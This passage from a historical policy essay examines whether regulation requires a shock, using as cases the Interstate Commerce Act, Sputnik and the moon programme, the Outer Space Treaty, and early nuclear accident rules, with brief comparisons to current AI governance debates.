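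### From Reagan's bill to the Interstate Commerce Act

John Reagan of Texas, the former postmaster general of the Confederacy, was the main advocate in the House for a federal law. His bill would have banned rebates, pools, and charging more for a short haul than for a longer one that included it. Shippers could have enforced it by suing in court. The House passed a version in December 1878, but it died in the Senate.

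*The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation* (Poole and Rosenthal, 1993) analyses every House vote on railroad regulation from 1878 to 1887. Before 1884 members' votes did not follow their usual alliances, which suggests that no stable coalition for regulation yet existed. By the end of 1884 one had formed, with Southern Democrats at its core. That December, Republicans threatened the coalition and nearly killed the regulation bill by proposing that it also ban racial discrimination on trains. The House passed the bill in January 1885, but the Senate again did not agree to it.

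The Senate preferred a commission to lawsuits. In 1885 a Senate committee under Shelby Cullom of Illinois took evidence from shippers, railroad managers and state officials around the country. It reported on 18 January 1886 that unjust discrimination was the worst abuse, and that only Congress could deal with it properly because most of the important traffic crossed state lines. Cullom's bill, which the Senate passed that May, would have created a commission. It was more flexible than Reagan's bill about short hauls and did not restrict pools. On 30 July the House chose Reagan's bill over Cullom's by 134 votes to 104, and then passed it by 195 to 41.

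Both chambers of Congress had already voted for a federal law when the Supreme Court decided the Wabash case on 25 October 1886. Illinois had accused the railroad of breaking the state's law against short-haul discrimination through the prices it charged at Peoria and Gilman. The Court ruled by six votes to three that a shipment from Illinois to New York was a single journey that only Congress could regulate, including the part inside Illinois. The majority reasoned that if each state set its own rules, a railroad crossing several states could face conflicting demands that stifled trade. American politicians are now having a similar argument about state AI laws. States could still regulate journeys within their borders, such as one from Cairo to Chicago.

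Justice Samuel Miller, who wrote the opinion, had been in the Munn majority. He accepted his share of responsibility for what the Court said in 1877 but explained that the judges had not fully considered journeys through several states. Waite, who had written the Munn opinion, dissented. Shippers with complaints about interstate rates now had neither a state nor a federal regulator to turn to.

The House and Senate then negotiated a single bill. Reagan's side got the bans on pools and rebates, and Cullom's side got a commission of five members. The House accepted the compromise on 21 January 1887 by 230 votes to 48. President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February, 102 days after the ruling. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* describes railroads as the first industry under federal regulation and attributes the law largely to decades of public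 demand. The first claim is slightly overstated, since Congress had passed steamboat safety laws in 1838 and 1852.

Historians disagree about how much the ruling mattered. Poole and Rosenthal think the debates before October 1886 show that some law was going to pass, and they quote the historian Gabriel Kolko, who considered the usual emphasis on Wabash "largely incorrect". Both chambers had voted for regulation by July, but they had disagreed about its form for years and could still have failed to reach a compromise. The ruling made failure worse for anyone who had relied on the states, so it probably hastened the agreement, much as the Exxon Valdez spill hastened the Oil Pollution Act. The House votes cannot settle the matter, because both the legal position and the bill changed between July and January.

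### Why the commission was weak for 19 years

The *Interstate Commerce Act* of 1887 covered continuous journeys by rail, or by rail and water, from one state or territory to another. It required "reasonable and just" rates without defining them, and it did not say whether the commission could set a new rate after finding an old one unreasonable. The short-haul rule applied only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions", which the act also left undefined. Isaiah Sharfman, an economist who wrote a history of the commission, called this approach "tentative and experimental". Congress was unsure how far its power went, according to the encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*.

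A railroad could ignore the commission's orders until a federal court enforced them. The court could hear the evidence afresh, so some companies saved their best evidence for court. Witnesses could also refuse to answer questions if their answers might incriminate them, as the Supreme Court allowed a Chicago grain dealer to do in 1892 when he was asked about rebates. Congress responded in February 1893 with a law that made such witnesses testify but protected them from prosecution.

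Two rulings in 1897 did more damage. For about ten years the commission had been naming a reasonable rate whenever it condemned an unreasonable one. In May the Supreme Court held, in a case about freight from Cincinnati and Chicago to the South, that the commission had no authority to set future rates. That was a legislative power, and the Court would not assume that Congress had delegated it without saying so. The commission could still declare that an old rate had been too high, but the railroad could then cut the rate by a few cents, and the shipper would have to begin another case.

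In November the Court ruled, in a case about freight to Troy, Alabama, that competition could make the circumstances of two towns dissimilar. Railroads usually charged more for the short haul because the distant town had competition and the nearer one did not, so the ruling let them use that competition to justify the higher charge. The short-haul rule had little force until Congress removed the phrase about similar circumstances in 1910.

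Congress repaired the law in stages. The Elkins Act of February 1903 made any departure from a railroad's published rates an offence, and it punished the customer who took a rebate as well as the company that gave one. Railroads had reason to welcome it, since large customers had been extracting rebates by threatening to take their business elsewhere.

Most railroads fought the Hepburn Act of 29 June 1906, which gave the commission the power the Court had denied it. After a complaint and a hearing, the commission could set a maximum rate, and the railroad had to obey unless a court suspended the order. The Act also let the commission prescribe how railroads kept their accounts, so that it could check their cost claims. Nothing resembling a disaster prompted this law either. In December 1904, soon after winning an election, President Theodore Roosevelt had asked Congress to let the commission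 set rates. The House passed a bill within months, but the Senate took more than a year longer.

### Who wanted regulation?

The traditional explanation for railroad regulation is that farmers and other shippers demanded protection from monopolies. This fits the Granger laws and the complaints to the Cullom committee. It also fits the fall in short-haul prices after 1887, which most historians agree took place.

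Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railroad managers themselves wanted federal control. Their pools kept collapsing because members secretly cut prices and no court would enforce the agreements, but a government that policed prices could stop the cutting. In support, *The Progressive Era* quotes a report from this period by Joseph Nimmo, the head of the government's railroad statistics. Nimmo wrote that managers generally saw a confederation of railroads under government control as the only practicable remedy for discrimination. Prices on long routes rose after the Act, as Kolko's theory predicts.

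But the Act banned pools, the arrangement these managers most wanted to legalize. Poole and Rosenthal also found that representatives from states with more railroad capital and more profitable railroads were less likely to vote for the final bill. Kolko's account fits the Elkins Act better than the 1887 law.

A third explanation treats the law as a bargain that helped some railroads and some shippers at the expense of others. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1987), in *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, point out that a railroad could obey the short-haul rule by cutting the short-haul price, raising the long-haul price, or both. In the earlier example, the company keeps $46 when it carries one car from Peoria at $39 and one from Gilman at $65. If it has to charge the same for both, it keeps more than $46 at any price above $52. At $60, it keeps $62, Gilman's shippers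 save $5, and Peoria's shippers pay $21 more.

This works only if the rival lines in Peoria raise their prices too, because otherwise the company would lose its customers there. The same rule gave the rivals a reason to raise their prices if they also had captive customers along their routes. In the Wabash opinion, Justice Miller had assumed that the Illinois law would raise Peoria's price to Gilman's rather than lower Gilman's.

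Gilligan and colleagues tested the idea with the prices of shares and other securities, which should rise if investors expect a law to increase a company's profits. Their results suggest that both railroads and short-haul shippers gained. The railroads that benefited most had many short-haul customers and had faced little state regulation. They found no sign that the Act helped companies collude. In *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* (1989), they add that the bargain reflected the structure of Congress, since committees could block proposals and any bill needed a majority in both chambers.

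Poole and Rosenthal accept much of the economics but doubt that it explains the votes. On the choice between Reagan's bill and Cullom's, a model based on each member's general voting record classified 92% of the votes correctly, compared with 81% for a model using Gilligan and colleagues' economic measures. Members from the former Confederate states backed Reagan's bill by 57 to 4, although the House debate was mostly about routes between Chicago and New York. Southerners may have wanted to take something back from the Northern investors who increasingly owned their railroads. Neither model predicted the final vote much better than guessing that everyone voted yes, which would have been right 83% of the time.

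The bargain explains the Act's contents better than either simpler account, and the voting records help explain who supported it. In all of these accounts, organised groups had lasting reasons to want a law, and none relies on a disaster to explain it.

### The three delays

The United States had about 9,000 miles of railroad in 1850, so that year is a reasonable date for the start of wide use. The other dates depend on whether the trigger was the Wabash ruling or the Illinois constitution of 1870, the first success of the state campaigns. The table ends with the Hepburn Act, which gave the commission real control over rates.

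| Delay | If Wabash was the trigger | If the Illinois constitution was the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use to trigger | 36 years | 20 years |
| Trigger to federal law | 102 days | about 17 years |
| Federal law to power over rates | 19 years | 19 years |

Both columns total about 56 years. Counting from Wabash makes Congress look as quick as Parliament was after Armagh, but this only moves the years of campaigning into the first row. The 19 years in the last row slightly overstate the delay, since short-haul prices fell soon after 1887 and railroads had to publish their rates from that year.

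Whether the Interstate Commerce Act counts as government acting without a shock depends on how one classifies Wabash. The ruling was sudden, and scholars who follow Baumgartner and Jones would call it a shock. It would not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it neither hurt anyone nor revealed a new danger. It removed an existing form of regulation and left Congress to replace it. The panic and the strike were much closer to what people usually mean by a crisis, and neither produced a federal law on rates. Under Birkland's definition, the Act is therefore a counterexample to the claim that government needs a shock, as is the Safety Appliance Act.

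A defender of the weaker claim could argue that a real crisis over rates might have shortened the 17 years. That is possible, but it would not have shortened the 19 years that followed. Congress could have avoided many of those years by stating in 1887 that the commission could set rates, though such a bill might not have passed.

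## Sputnik, the moon programme and the Outer Space Treaty, 1957–1967

The space race supports the shock claim better than the railroads do. The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Within 11 months, the United States had a new military research agency, a civilian space agency and a large federal education programme. But all three were meant to help the country compete. The main rules on what governments may do in space came almost a decade later, in the Outer Space Treaty.

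### Why a harmless satellite caused alarm

Sputnik was a 184-pound metal sphere, 22 inches across, with a radio transmitter inside. The alarm was about the rocket that had launched it, since the satellite itself was harmless. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 18,000 miles an hour. A warhead fired from the Soviet Union at the United States has to go almost as fast, so a rocket that can launch a heavy satellite can also carry a warhead between continents. The Soviet rocket, the R-7, was a ballistic missile, and the Soviet government had announced a successful test of it that August. According to American Heritage, American war planners had been confident of fighting off Soviet bombers but had no comparable defence against missiles.

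Sputnik did not prove that the Soviets had a usable weapon, because a missile also needs accurate guidance and a warhead small enough for it to carry. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), explains that Soviet guidance systems lagged behind American ones and that Soviet nuclear warheads did not yet fit inside the rocket's nose cone. The Soviets had built such a powerful rocket partly because they could not make their equipment light. Officials in Washington did not yet know this, and Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog, added to the alarm in November.

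The launch was not a complete surprise. Both countries had promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, and the White House had announced the American project in July 1955. The US Army could have launched a satellite first. In September 1956 one of its rockets climbed 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite, but officials had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one on board.

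President Dwight Eisenhower's administration had assigned the American satellite to a separate Navy project, Vanguard, whose new rocket would not be ready before 1958. This kept the satellite from interfering with missile work and allowed scientists to share its data. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Twinkle, twinkle, little ball*, Eisenhower also wanted to establish that any country's satellites could pass over any other country, because the United States was developing spy satellites. No government protested when Sputnik crossed its territory, so the Soviet launch helped establish this principle.

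Eisenhower also had better evidence than the public about Soviet missiles. American U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet territory since 1956, and the pictures showed that the Soviets were still testing their missile and had not prepared to deploy it. The Soviets were at most a few months ahead. Eisenhower could have answered many of his critics by revealing the flights, but he refused to put them at risk. The public learned of the launch as soon as most officials did, as with Birkland's focusing events. But only a few officials had the information to judge what it meant, and secrecy prevented them from calming an alarm they thought was exaggerated.

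### Did the public panic?

Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions about national security "one iota". He defended the existing programme and said the United States had never been in a race. But Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on the country's satellites and missiles on 25 November, and in January he told Democratic senators that the winners of the race for outer space would be "masters of infinity" with total control over the earth.

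Johnson had political reasons to hold the hearings. He and Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first to demand an investigation, were both leading candidates for the 1960 presidential nomination. Symington wanted to blame Eisenhower, while some Republicans wanted to blame his predecessor, Harry Truman. Johnson hoped that running a more bipartisan inquiry would make him look presidential and all of them petty.

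Two events that winter made Eisenhower's position harder to defend. On 6 December a Vanguard rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of the press. Later that month the Washington Post published a summary of the secret Gaither Report, written by a committee that Eisenhower had appointed in April 1957 to study fallout shelters. The committee had gone well beyond that task. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground, and it recommended increasing the planned number of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. Its most urgent proposals would have cost $3–5 billion a year.

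Historians disagree about how far ordinary Americans shared the alarm. Robert Divine argues in *The Sputnik Challenge* that Eisenhower was right to avoid drastic measures but failed to convince the public that it was safe. Yanek Mieczkowski replies that most people did not panic, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis. Defence companies and scientists also saw a chance to get more government money. Newspapers encouraged fear. Wilkinson describes in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* how the press had, within 48 hours, presented the satellite as proof that Soviet missiles were superior. But some readers wrote in to defend Eisenhower or to object to the talk of a crisis.

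Polls from the time fit Mieczkowski's account better. In a survey by Claude Robinson, 95% of Americans had heard of Sputnik, but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. About 80% thought the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up, and only 39% thought Eisenhower had failed to provide leadership. However, Robinson added to his data after the first American satellite reached orbit, so some respondents may have been less worried than they would have been in October.

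People did worry about missiles. Half of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in developing them, according to a Gallup poll reported by American Heritage. Eisenhower's popularity fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but a weak economy and the crisis over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, could explain much of this. Robinson concluded that the decline occurred in the summer and that Sputnik did not add to it.

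Foreign opinion gave officials another reason to respond. The United States Information Agency, which studied it, reported on 17 October that the satellite had severely damaged American prestige and that allies were worried about the military balance, according to NASA, which later published the document.

If Mieczkowski is right, a shock can change policy without frightening most of the public, as long as influential people consider the event important or useful and their opponents cannot risk looking complacent. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs use events in much the same way.

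### What changed in 1958

Most of the measures of 1958 built on something that already existed.

| Area | Before Sputnik | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First satellite | Vanguard, with the Army's rocket held back | The Army launched Explorer 1 early in 1958 |
| Military research | Separate Army, Navy and Air Force space projects | The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), from February 1958, oversaw them all |
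| Civilian space | An aeronautics agency founded in 1915 | Congress turned it into NASA under an Act of 29 July 1958 |
| Education | A plan to improve science and mathematics teaching, and House hearings on student aid | The National Defense Education Act of 2 September 1958 provided about $1 billion over four years |
| Basic science | The National Science Foundation, with $40 million for fiscal year 1958 | $134 million for fiscal year 1959 |

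ARPA was the quickest to set up, because the Defense Department could create it without waiting for a detailed new law. Critics blamed rivalry between the armed services for delays in missile and satellite work, so the department put all military space projects under ARPA. The agency later became known for funding the research network that led to the internet, although the department had not created the agency for that purpose.

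A civilian space agency was more controversial. Senators introduced bills to put the Atomic Energy Commission or a new department of science in charge of space. Eisenhower at first wanted to leave the space programme with the military, since its spy satellites interested him most. He told Republican leaders in February that he would rather have a good missile than hit the moon, because "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" His science advisers preferred a civilian agency and recommended expanding the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had studied flight for over 40 years and had a record of working with the military. Its roughly 8,000 staff and several laboratories became part of NASA when the new agency opened on 1 October.

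Congress took less than four months to pass Eisenhower's NASA bill. Johnson insisted on adding a council to advise the president on space. Eisenhower disliked the idea but gave in to avoid delay.

The education law had an even longer history. Eisenhower had asked Congress for money to build classrooms, but amendments about desegregation had complicated the bills two years in a row. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, later recalled that he and the president had shifted their attention to science and mathematics teaching before Sputnik. In the House, a subcommittee under Carl Elliott of Alabama had started hearings on student aid in August 1957. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate's education committee, saw that Congress might accept an education bill if it was called a defence bill. The resulting law paid for science equipment, language teaching and graduate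 fellowships. Eisenhower had also requested 10,000 scholarships a year, but the House replaced them with loans.

Sputnik probably ended a deadlock over this bill, which was already a familiar proposal, as the Exxon Valdez spill did for oil pollution law. It had a larger effect on NASA. The organisation already existed, but Eisenhower had shown no interest in a big civilian space programme before October 1957 and might never have proposed one without Sputnik.

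Sputnik raised defence spending by less than the most vocal commentators wanted. The defence budget rose by about $2 billion in response to the satellite, the Gaither Report and claims that the United States had fallen behind in missiles. Eisenhower thought even this was unnecessary. Much of the growth in missile spending had come before Sputnik, with the total rising from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, told him in December 1957 that American missile work was progressing impressively and trailed the Soviet effort mainly because it had started later. By 1963 officials had concluded that the feared "missile gap" had never developed.

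### How Kennedy chose the moon

NASA wanted to send people to the moon well before any president agreed to pay for it. The agency's history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* records that NASA had a project called Apollo and, on 25 October 1960, hired three aerospace companies to study it. On 6 January 1961 the agency set up another study under the engineer George Low, according to NASA. Low's group reported in February that a landing was possible within the decade. Eisenhower had refused to approve the cost, and NASA's history concludes that "the decisive stimulus was still lacking".

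John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. John Logsdon, a political scientist who wrote the standard account of the moon decision, found no clear sign that Kennedy wanted to do more in space. *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, a chapter of that account, describes the new administration's signals as ambiguous even about whether NASA would keep running a large programme of its own. According to The Space Review, when NASA's administrator, James Webb, asked for more money in March, Kennedy funded faster work on the large Saturn rocket but not on the Apollo spacecraft. Apollo's planned mission at the time was to fly around the moon without landing.

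On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Five days later, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. On 20 April Kennedy sent Johnson, by then his vice president, a one-page memo. Letters of Note's *Is there a space program which we could win?* (2010) links the memo to both humiliations. Kennedy asked whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in orbit, a trip around the moon, a landing with or without a crew, or any other dramatic project. The space council, which Johnson chaired, answered him. Johnson had made Eisenhower accept the council in 1958 as part of the response to Sputnik.

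Von Braun told Johnson that a moon landing, though the hardest project, gave the United States its best chance of beating the Soviets. The Soviets had more powerful rockets and could probably launch a small orbiting laboratory first. They might also be first to send a crew around the moon. But landing a crew and bringing it home needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so both sides would have to build a new one and the Soviet lead would matter much less. Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), a memo he sent Kennedy on 28 April, named a lunar landing in 1966 or 1967 as the earliest dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviets.

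Webb and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, recommended the moon landing on 8 May as part of a wider programme. They justified it mainly on grounds of national prestige and did not claim much immediate scientific or military value for it. NASA had aimed for 1967, but Webb advised against promising such an early date, according to *The NASA Position*. Kennedy therefore asked Congress on 25 May for a landing "before this decade is out". He made the request 43 days after Gagarin's flight, having declined in March to speed up the project.

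The effects of Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs are harder to separate. Time's *We Chose to Go to the Moon* reports that Logsdon's later book, *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*, portrays Kennedy as desperate to catch up with the Soviets, especially after the invasion failed. But Kennedy had already met with others to discuss catching up in space on 14 April, three days before the landing in Cuba. Gagarin's flight had probably put the question on his agenda, while the defeat made a bold answer more attractive. Some uncertainty remains because much of the early evidence came from interviews. Logsdon wrote in GW Magazine that he had interviewed nearly everyone involved for his 1970 book except Kennedy, his brother Robert, Johnson and McNamara, and that documents released later filled some of the gaps.

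Kennedy's remarks at a recorded meeting in November 1962 support the view that he mainly wanted to beat the Soviets. Two months after the Rice University speech that Buchanan quoted to Klein, he told Webb that he was "not that interested in space" and that reaching the moon first was the priority. But in September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the moon together, and Logsdon considers his interest in cooperation serious. If it was, Kennedy chose to compete after Gagarin's flight and was prepared to revise that choice, although the Soviets did not take up his offer before he died.

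### What the public thought of the cost

Kennedy told Congress that the new space programme would need an extra $7–9 billion over five years. Apollo eventually cost about $25 billion. NASA's share of federal spending rose nearly fivefold in five years and then fell almost as quickly.

| Fiscal year | NASA spending | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $0.7 billion | 0.9% |
| 1963 | $2.6 billion | 2.3% |
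| 1966 | $5.9 billion | 4.4% |
| 1969 | $4.3 billion | 2.3% |
| 1975 | $3.3 billion | 1.0% |

Public enthusiasm does not explain the increase. In May 1961, shortly before Kennedy's speech, Gallup asked Americans whether they would like to see $40 billion spent on sending a man to the moon. 33% said yes and 58% said no. That figure was higher than NASA's estimates, which may have reduced support. But the historian Roger Launius, who collected polls from the whole decade, found that 45–60% of Americans usually thought the government was spending too much on space. A majority considered Apollo worth its cost only in a poll taken around the first landing in July 1969.

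Spending began to fall three years before that landing. Most of the expensive development work was past its peak by then, and the Vietnam War and President Johnson's social programmes competed for money. Officials were also losing interest in another race. A 1966 State Department policy paper, quoted by the Office of the Historian, found "no compelling reasons" in foreign policy for an early commitment to new goals after the moon. Gagarin's flight had made a large commitment possible, and contracts and jobs across the country helped sustain it, but neither won NASA a permanently larger budget.

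### The Outer Space Treaty

While the two governments raced to the moon, they also negotiated limits on what either could do there. The Outer Space Treaty, signed on 27 January 1967, forbids any country to claim the moon or another celestial body as its territory. It bans stationing nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space, and it bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies. Countries must treat astronauts as envoys of humanity and help them in an emergency. The treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or missiles that pass through space on their way to a target.

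Diplomats had much of the treaty's text ready before negotiations began. Buono's *A Celestial Magna Carta* (2025), a history of the treaty, traces this preparation to lawyers who were debating rules for space before Sputnik. Many of them thought governments had missed their chance to control the atomic bomb by waiting too long after 1945. Others, including some lawyers at NASA and the State Department, wanted to wait until they knew more about spaceflight. They compared writing space law early to writing a highway code without knowing what cars could do.

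The early drafters were too ambitious. William Hyman, a New York lawyer, proposed a "Magna Carta of Space" in 1961 that would have banned war in space forever, and governments ignored it. But the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 had already barred military activity from a continent and set aside disputes over territory. United Nations resolutions in 1961 and 1963 applied similar ideas to space, and one of them called on countries not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The resolutions were not binding, but some of their passages appeared word for word in the American and Soviet drafts of 1966. Arthur Goldberg, the American negotiator, later recalled that the two sides agreed on 80% of the treaty before they started negotiating.

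Neither side had to give up much, which also helped. A bomb in orbit is expensive to launch and difficult to maintain. It passes over a given target only at certain times, and it needs a rocket to bring it down accurately. A missile on land or in a submarine can do the same job more cheaply and reliably. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defense secretary, admitted to senators that the Soviets could secretly orbit a few nuclear weapons, but said that so few would not be a significant threat. This made the treaty acceptable even though nobody could inspect satellites in orbit. Both countries also kept their spy satellites, which they valued far more than orbiting bombs.

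The approaching moon landing gave the negotiators a deadline. Goldberg had warned in December 1965 that the world would need a treaty within a few years. Less than two months later, a Soviet craft made the first soft landing on the moon. State Department officials feared that astronauts might arrive before countries had agreed to forbid territorial claims. On 7 May, Johnson said in his *Statement by the President on the Need for a Treaty* (1966) that "the time is ripe for action". When he submitted the American draft in June, Goldberg (1966) argued against any delay, citing the speed of progress in space.

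Both sides may have been more willing to sign because neither knew who would win the race to the moon. A country that might lose would benefit from a rule that stopped the winner from claiming it. The Space Review's *LBJ's Space Race* makes a version of this argument, and adds that Johnson wanted to free money for the Vietnam War. Henry Owen, the lead official on the 1966 State Department paper, wrote in a covering memo that slowing the space race would save money and ease the political strain of the war. The memo is good evidence that some officials wanted savings, but it does not show that savings were Johnson's main reason for the treaty. The article, whose author wants to end the ban on owning land in space, also states that space spending rose until the treaty passed. NASA's spending actually peaked in the fiscal year that ended in June 1966, before negotiations had begun.

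The talks still nearly failed over two practical questions. The United States wanted access to Soviet installations on the moon at all times, while the Soviets wanted visits to depend on reciprocity. The Soviets also demanded that any country hosting one side's satellite-tracking stations allow the other side's too. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. The Americans eventually accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits on the moon, and the Soviets dropped their demand on tracking stations.

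Poorer countries pressed for stronger terms. Brazil had a promise that space exploration would benefit all countries moved from the preamble into the first article. India objected that the treaty did not ban conventional weapons, but could not get a ban added. The UN committee agreed on a text on 8 December, and the General Assembly endorsed it on 19 December, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Less than nine months passed between Johnson's proposal and the signing. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none in April.

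How much the treaty restrained anyone is debatable. The historian Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space, and many scholars think the United States and the Soviet Union would not have signed if orbiting weapons had been more useful. Two days before the signing, the Soviets successfully tested a weapon designed to carry a nuclear warhead part of the way around the earth and approach the United States from the south, where American radar coverage was weakest. McNamara argued that the weapon did not break the treaty because it did not complete an orbit, and the tests carried no nuclear warheads. The Soviets stopped testing it in 1971, but a later Russian military report attributed the slowdown to weak American missile defences, which made the weapon less necessary, rather than to the treaty.

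Some early doubters later came to think more highly of the treaty. Craig Eisendrath, who worked on UN affairs at the State Department, wrote sceptically in May 1967 that there had been virtually no other arms control since the test ban of 1963, as The Foreign Service Journal (2017) recalls. Decades later, Buono cites him as one of two arms control advocates who judged the treaty highly durable despite its loopholes. No country is known to have broken the treaty's ban on stationing nuclear weapons in space by the time Buono wrote. The treaty probably did little to stop any weapon that either military badly wanted in 1967, but it made changing course later harder. The ban on claiming territory may have mattered more, because the United States was about to land on the moon and had promised not to claim it.

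### Did nuclear crises lead to the treaty?

A damaging nuclear explosion preceded the Outer Space Treaty, though it was not a disaster comparable to the Armagh crash, which preceded the railway law of 1889. On the night of 8 July 1962, Hawaii time, the United States detonated a 1.4-megaton bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. According to Buono's *The Cosmic Bomb*, another chapter of the same history, the explosion put out streetlights and cut telephone service on Oahu. It also added a belt of radiation around the earth that damaged at least six satellites, including Britain's first. Porteous (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that it damaged eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit and attributes the treaty to the recognition that nuclear weapons threaten everyone's satellites.

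Starfish Prime was a focusing event in some respects, since it suddenly harmed the owners of satellites. The extent of the damage was a surprise, but the government had planned the explosion, and people in Hawaii had gathered on beaches and rooftops to watch it. The test is also much more relevant to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, than to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban in August 1963, 13 months after the explosion.

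Even the test ban had other causes. The three governments had been negotiating since 1958, and public fear of radioactive fallout had grown since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Kennedy's scientific advisers also warned him that tests could endanger astronauts, according to the Stimson Center. In October 1962, the Soviet Union and the United States came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Many historians think this crisis made Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more willing to compromise. Their governments also set up their first direct communications link in 1963.

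The two crises could therefore have contributed indirectly to the Outer Space Treaty. The test ban showed that the rivals could agree on limits, and the UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit followed two months later. But American officials had wanted to keep bombs out of orbit before the Cuban crisis. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that the United States had no programme to put such weapons there. Neither crisis explains the ban on territorial claims, which came from the Antarctic precedent and the prospect of a moon landing. The gap of four and a half years also leaves time for other causes. The treaty is a reasonable example of restraint without an immediate shock, but it would be wrong to say nuclear danger played no part.

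### Shocks that speed up a technology and shocks that restrain it

The railway crash at Armagh and the launch of Sputnik both led to laws within a year, but they created opposite incentives. Armagh was a restraining shock, the kind that makes people fear the technology itself. People became afraid of trains without proper brakes, and Parliament made railway companies install better ones. Sputnik was an accelerating shock, which makes people fear falling behind in a technology. Americans feared that a rival had better rockets, so Congress paid for more rockets and engineers.

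The same event can encourage both restraint and competition. Starfish Prime strengthened the case for banning nuclear tests in space, but the US Air Force also learned from it that a nuclear explosion could disable satellites, and soon began work on an anti-satellite weapon based on that finding. Governments and interest groups can partly choose which lesson to draw. Eisenhower wanted to use Sputnik to improve science education without starting a race, and he partly succeeded until Gagarin's flight in 1961.

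A shock that speeds up government action can also create new dangers. Sputnik harmed nobody, but it prompted Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at a nuclear weapons laboratory, to suggest that nuclear explosions in space could create a radiation shield against missiles. Testing his idea was one of ARPA's first tasks, and the agency exploded three bombs in space in August and September 1958. Starfish Prime, a much larger successor to those tests, damaged other countries' satellites within five years of Sputnik's launch.

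Sputnik supports the claim that shocks produce action only if any kind of action counts. Someone who wants safety rules for a technology should not expect a similar event to produce them. People who called the Chinese AI model DeepSeek a "Sputnik moment" in 2025 were mostly worried about losing a lead, and Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* cites Sputnik and ARPA's successor, DARPA, to argue for a national effort to build AGI faster.

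Governments could also speed up work in space more easily than they could restrict it. Congress could fund NASA without asking the Soviet Union, and companies and universities across the country stood to gain from the money. A ban on weapons in space was of little use to either government unless the other accepted it, and reaching agreement required years of drafting and a subject on which both were able to compromise. A shock might have persuaded one government to seek such a treaty sooner, but it could also have made the treaty harder to sign if it left that government afraid of falling behind.

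## Shocks without rules and rules without shocks: nuclear accidents, ozone, gene research and COVID-19

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the British research institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. It says that international governance regimes have "rarely emerged from foresight alone" and cites the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the financial crisis of 2007–08 as precedents, since both led to rules. The histories of nuclear power, the ozone layer, gene research and pandemics also include shocks that did not lead to rules and rules that were adopted without a shock.

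### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. The instruments wrongly indicated that the valve had closed, so the operators misunderstood the problem and made it worse. Part of the reactor core melted. The dose at the edge of the site was about 1 millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year.

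The same kind of valve had already stuck open at plants in Ohio and Switzerland, where the operators noticed in time. Stephen Burns, then a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes both incidents in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018). The commission had received a report on the Ohio incident, but nobody there had clear responsibility for warning other plants. The commission heard about the Swiss incident only after Three Mile Island. The industry could have learned most of the accident's lessons from either near miss, but too few people knew about them.

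American rules changed quickly after the accident. In 1980 the commission approved a long list of improvements to the design and operation of plants, and it required companies to prepare and practise emergency plans. It could do much of this with the powers it already had over licences, whereas British railway inspectors had lacked such powers over existing lines before Armagh. The companies also set up an institute to inspect their own plants. The accident affected policy in other countries too, and Sweden froze its nuclear programme after a referendum in 1980.

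But no treaty followed. The United States wanted a treaty on emergency assistance, which governments had tried and failed to agree on in the 1960s. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the United Nations, convened experts to discuss the subject. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains that officials saw the benefits of a binding agreement but expected it to take time, so they decided to write voluntary guidelines first. The IAEA issued guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on sharing information about accidents in 1985.

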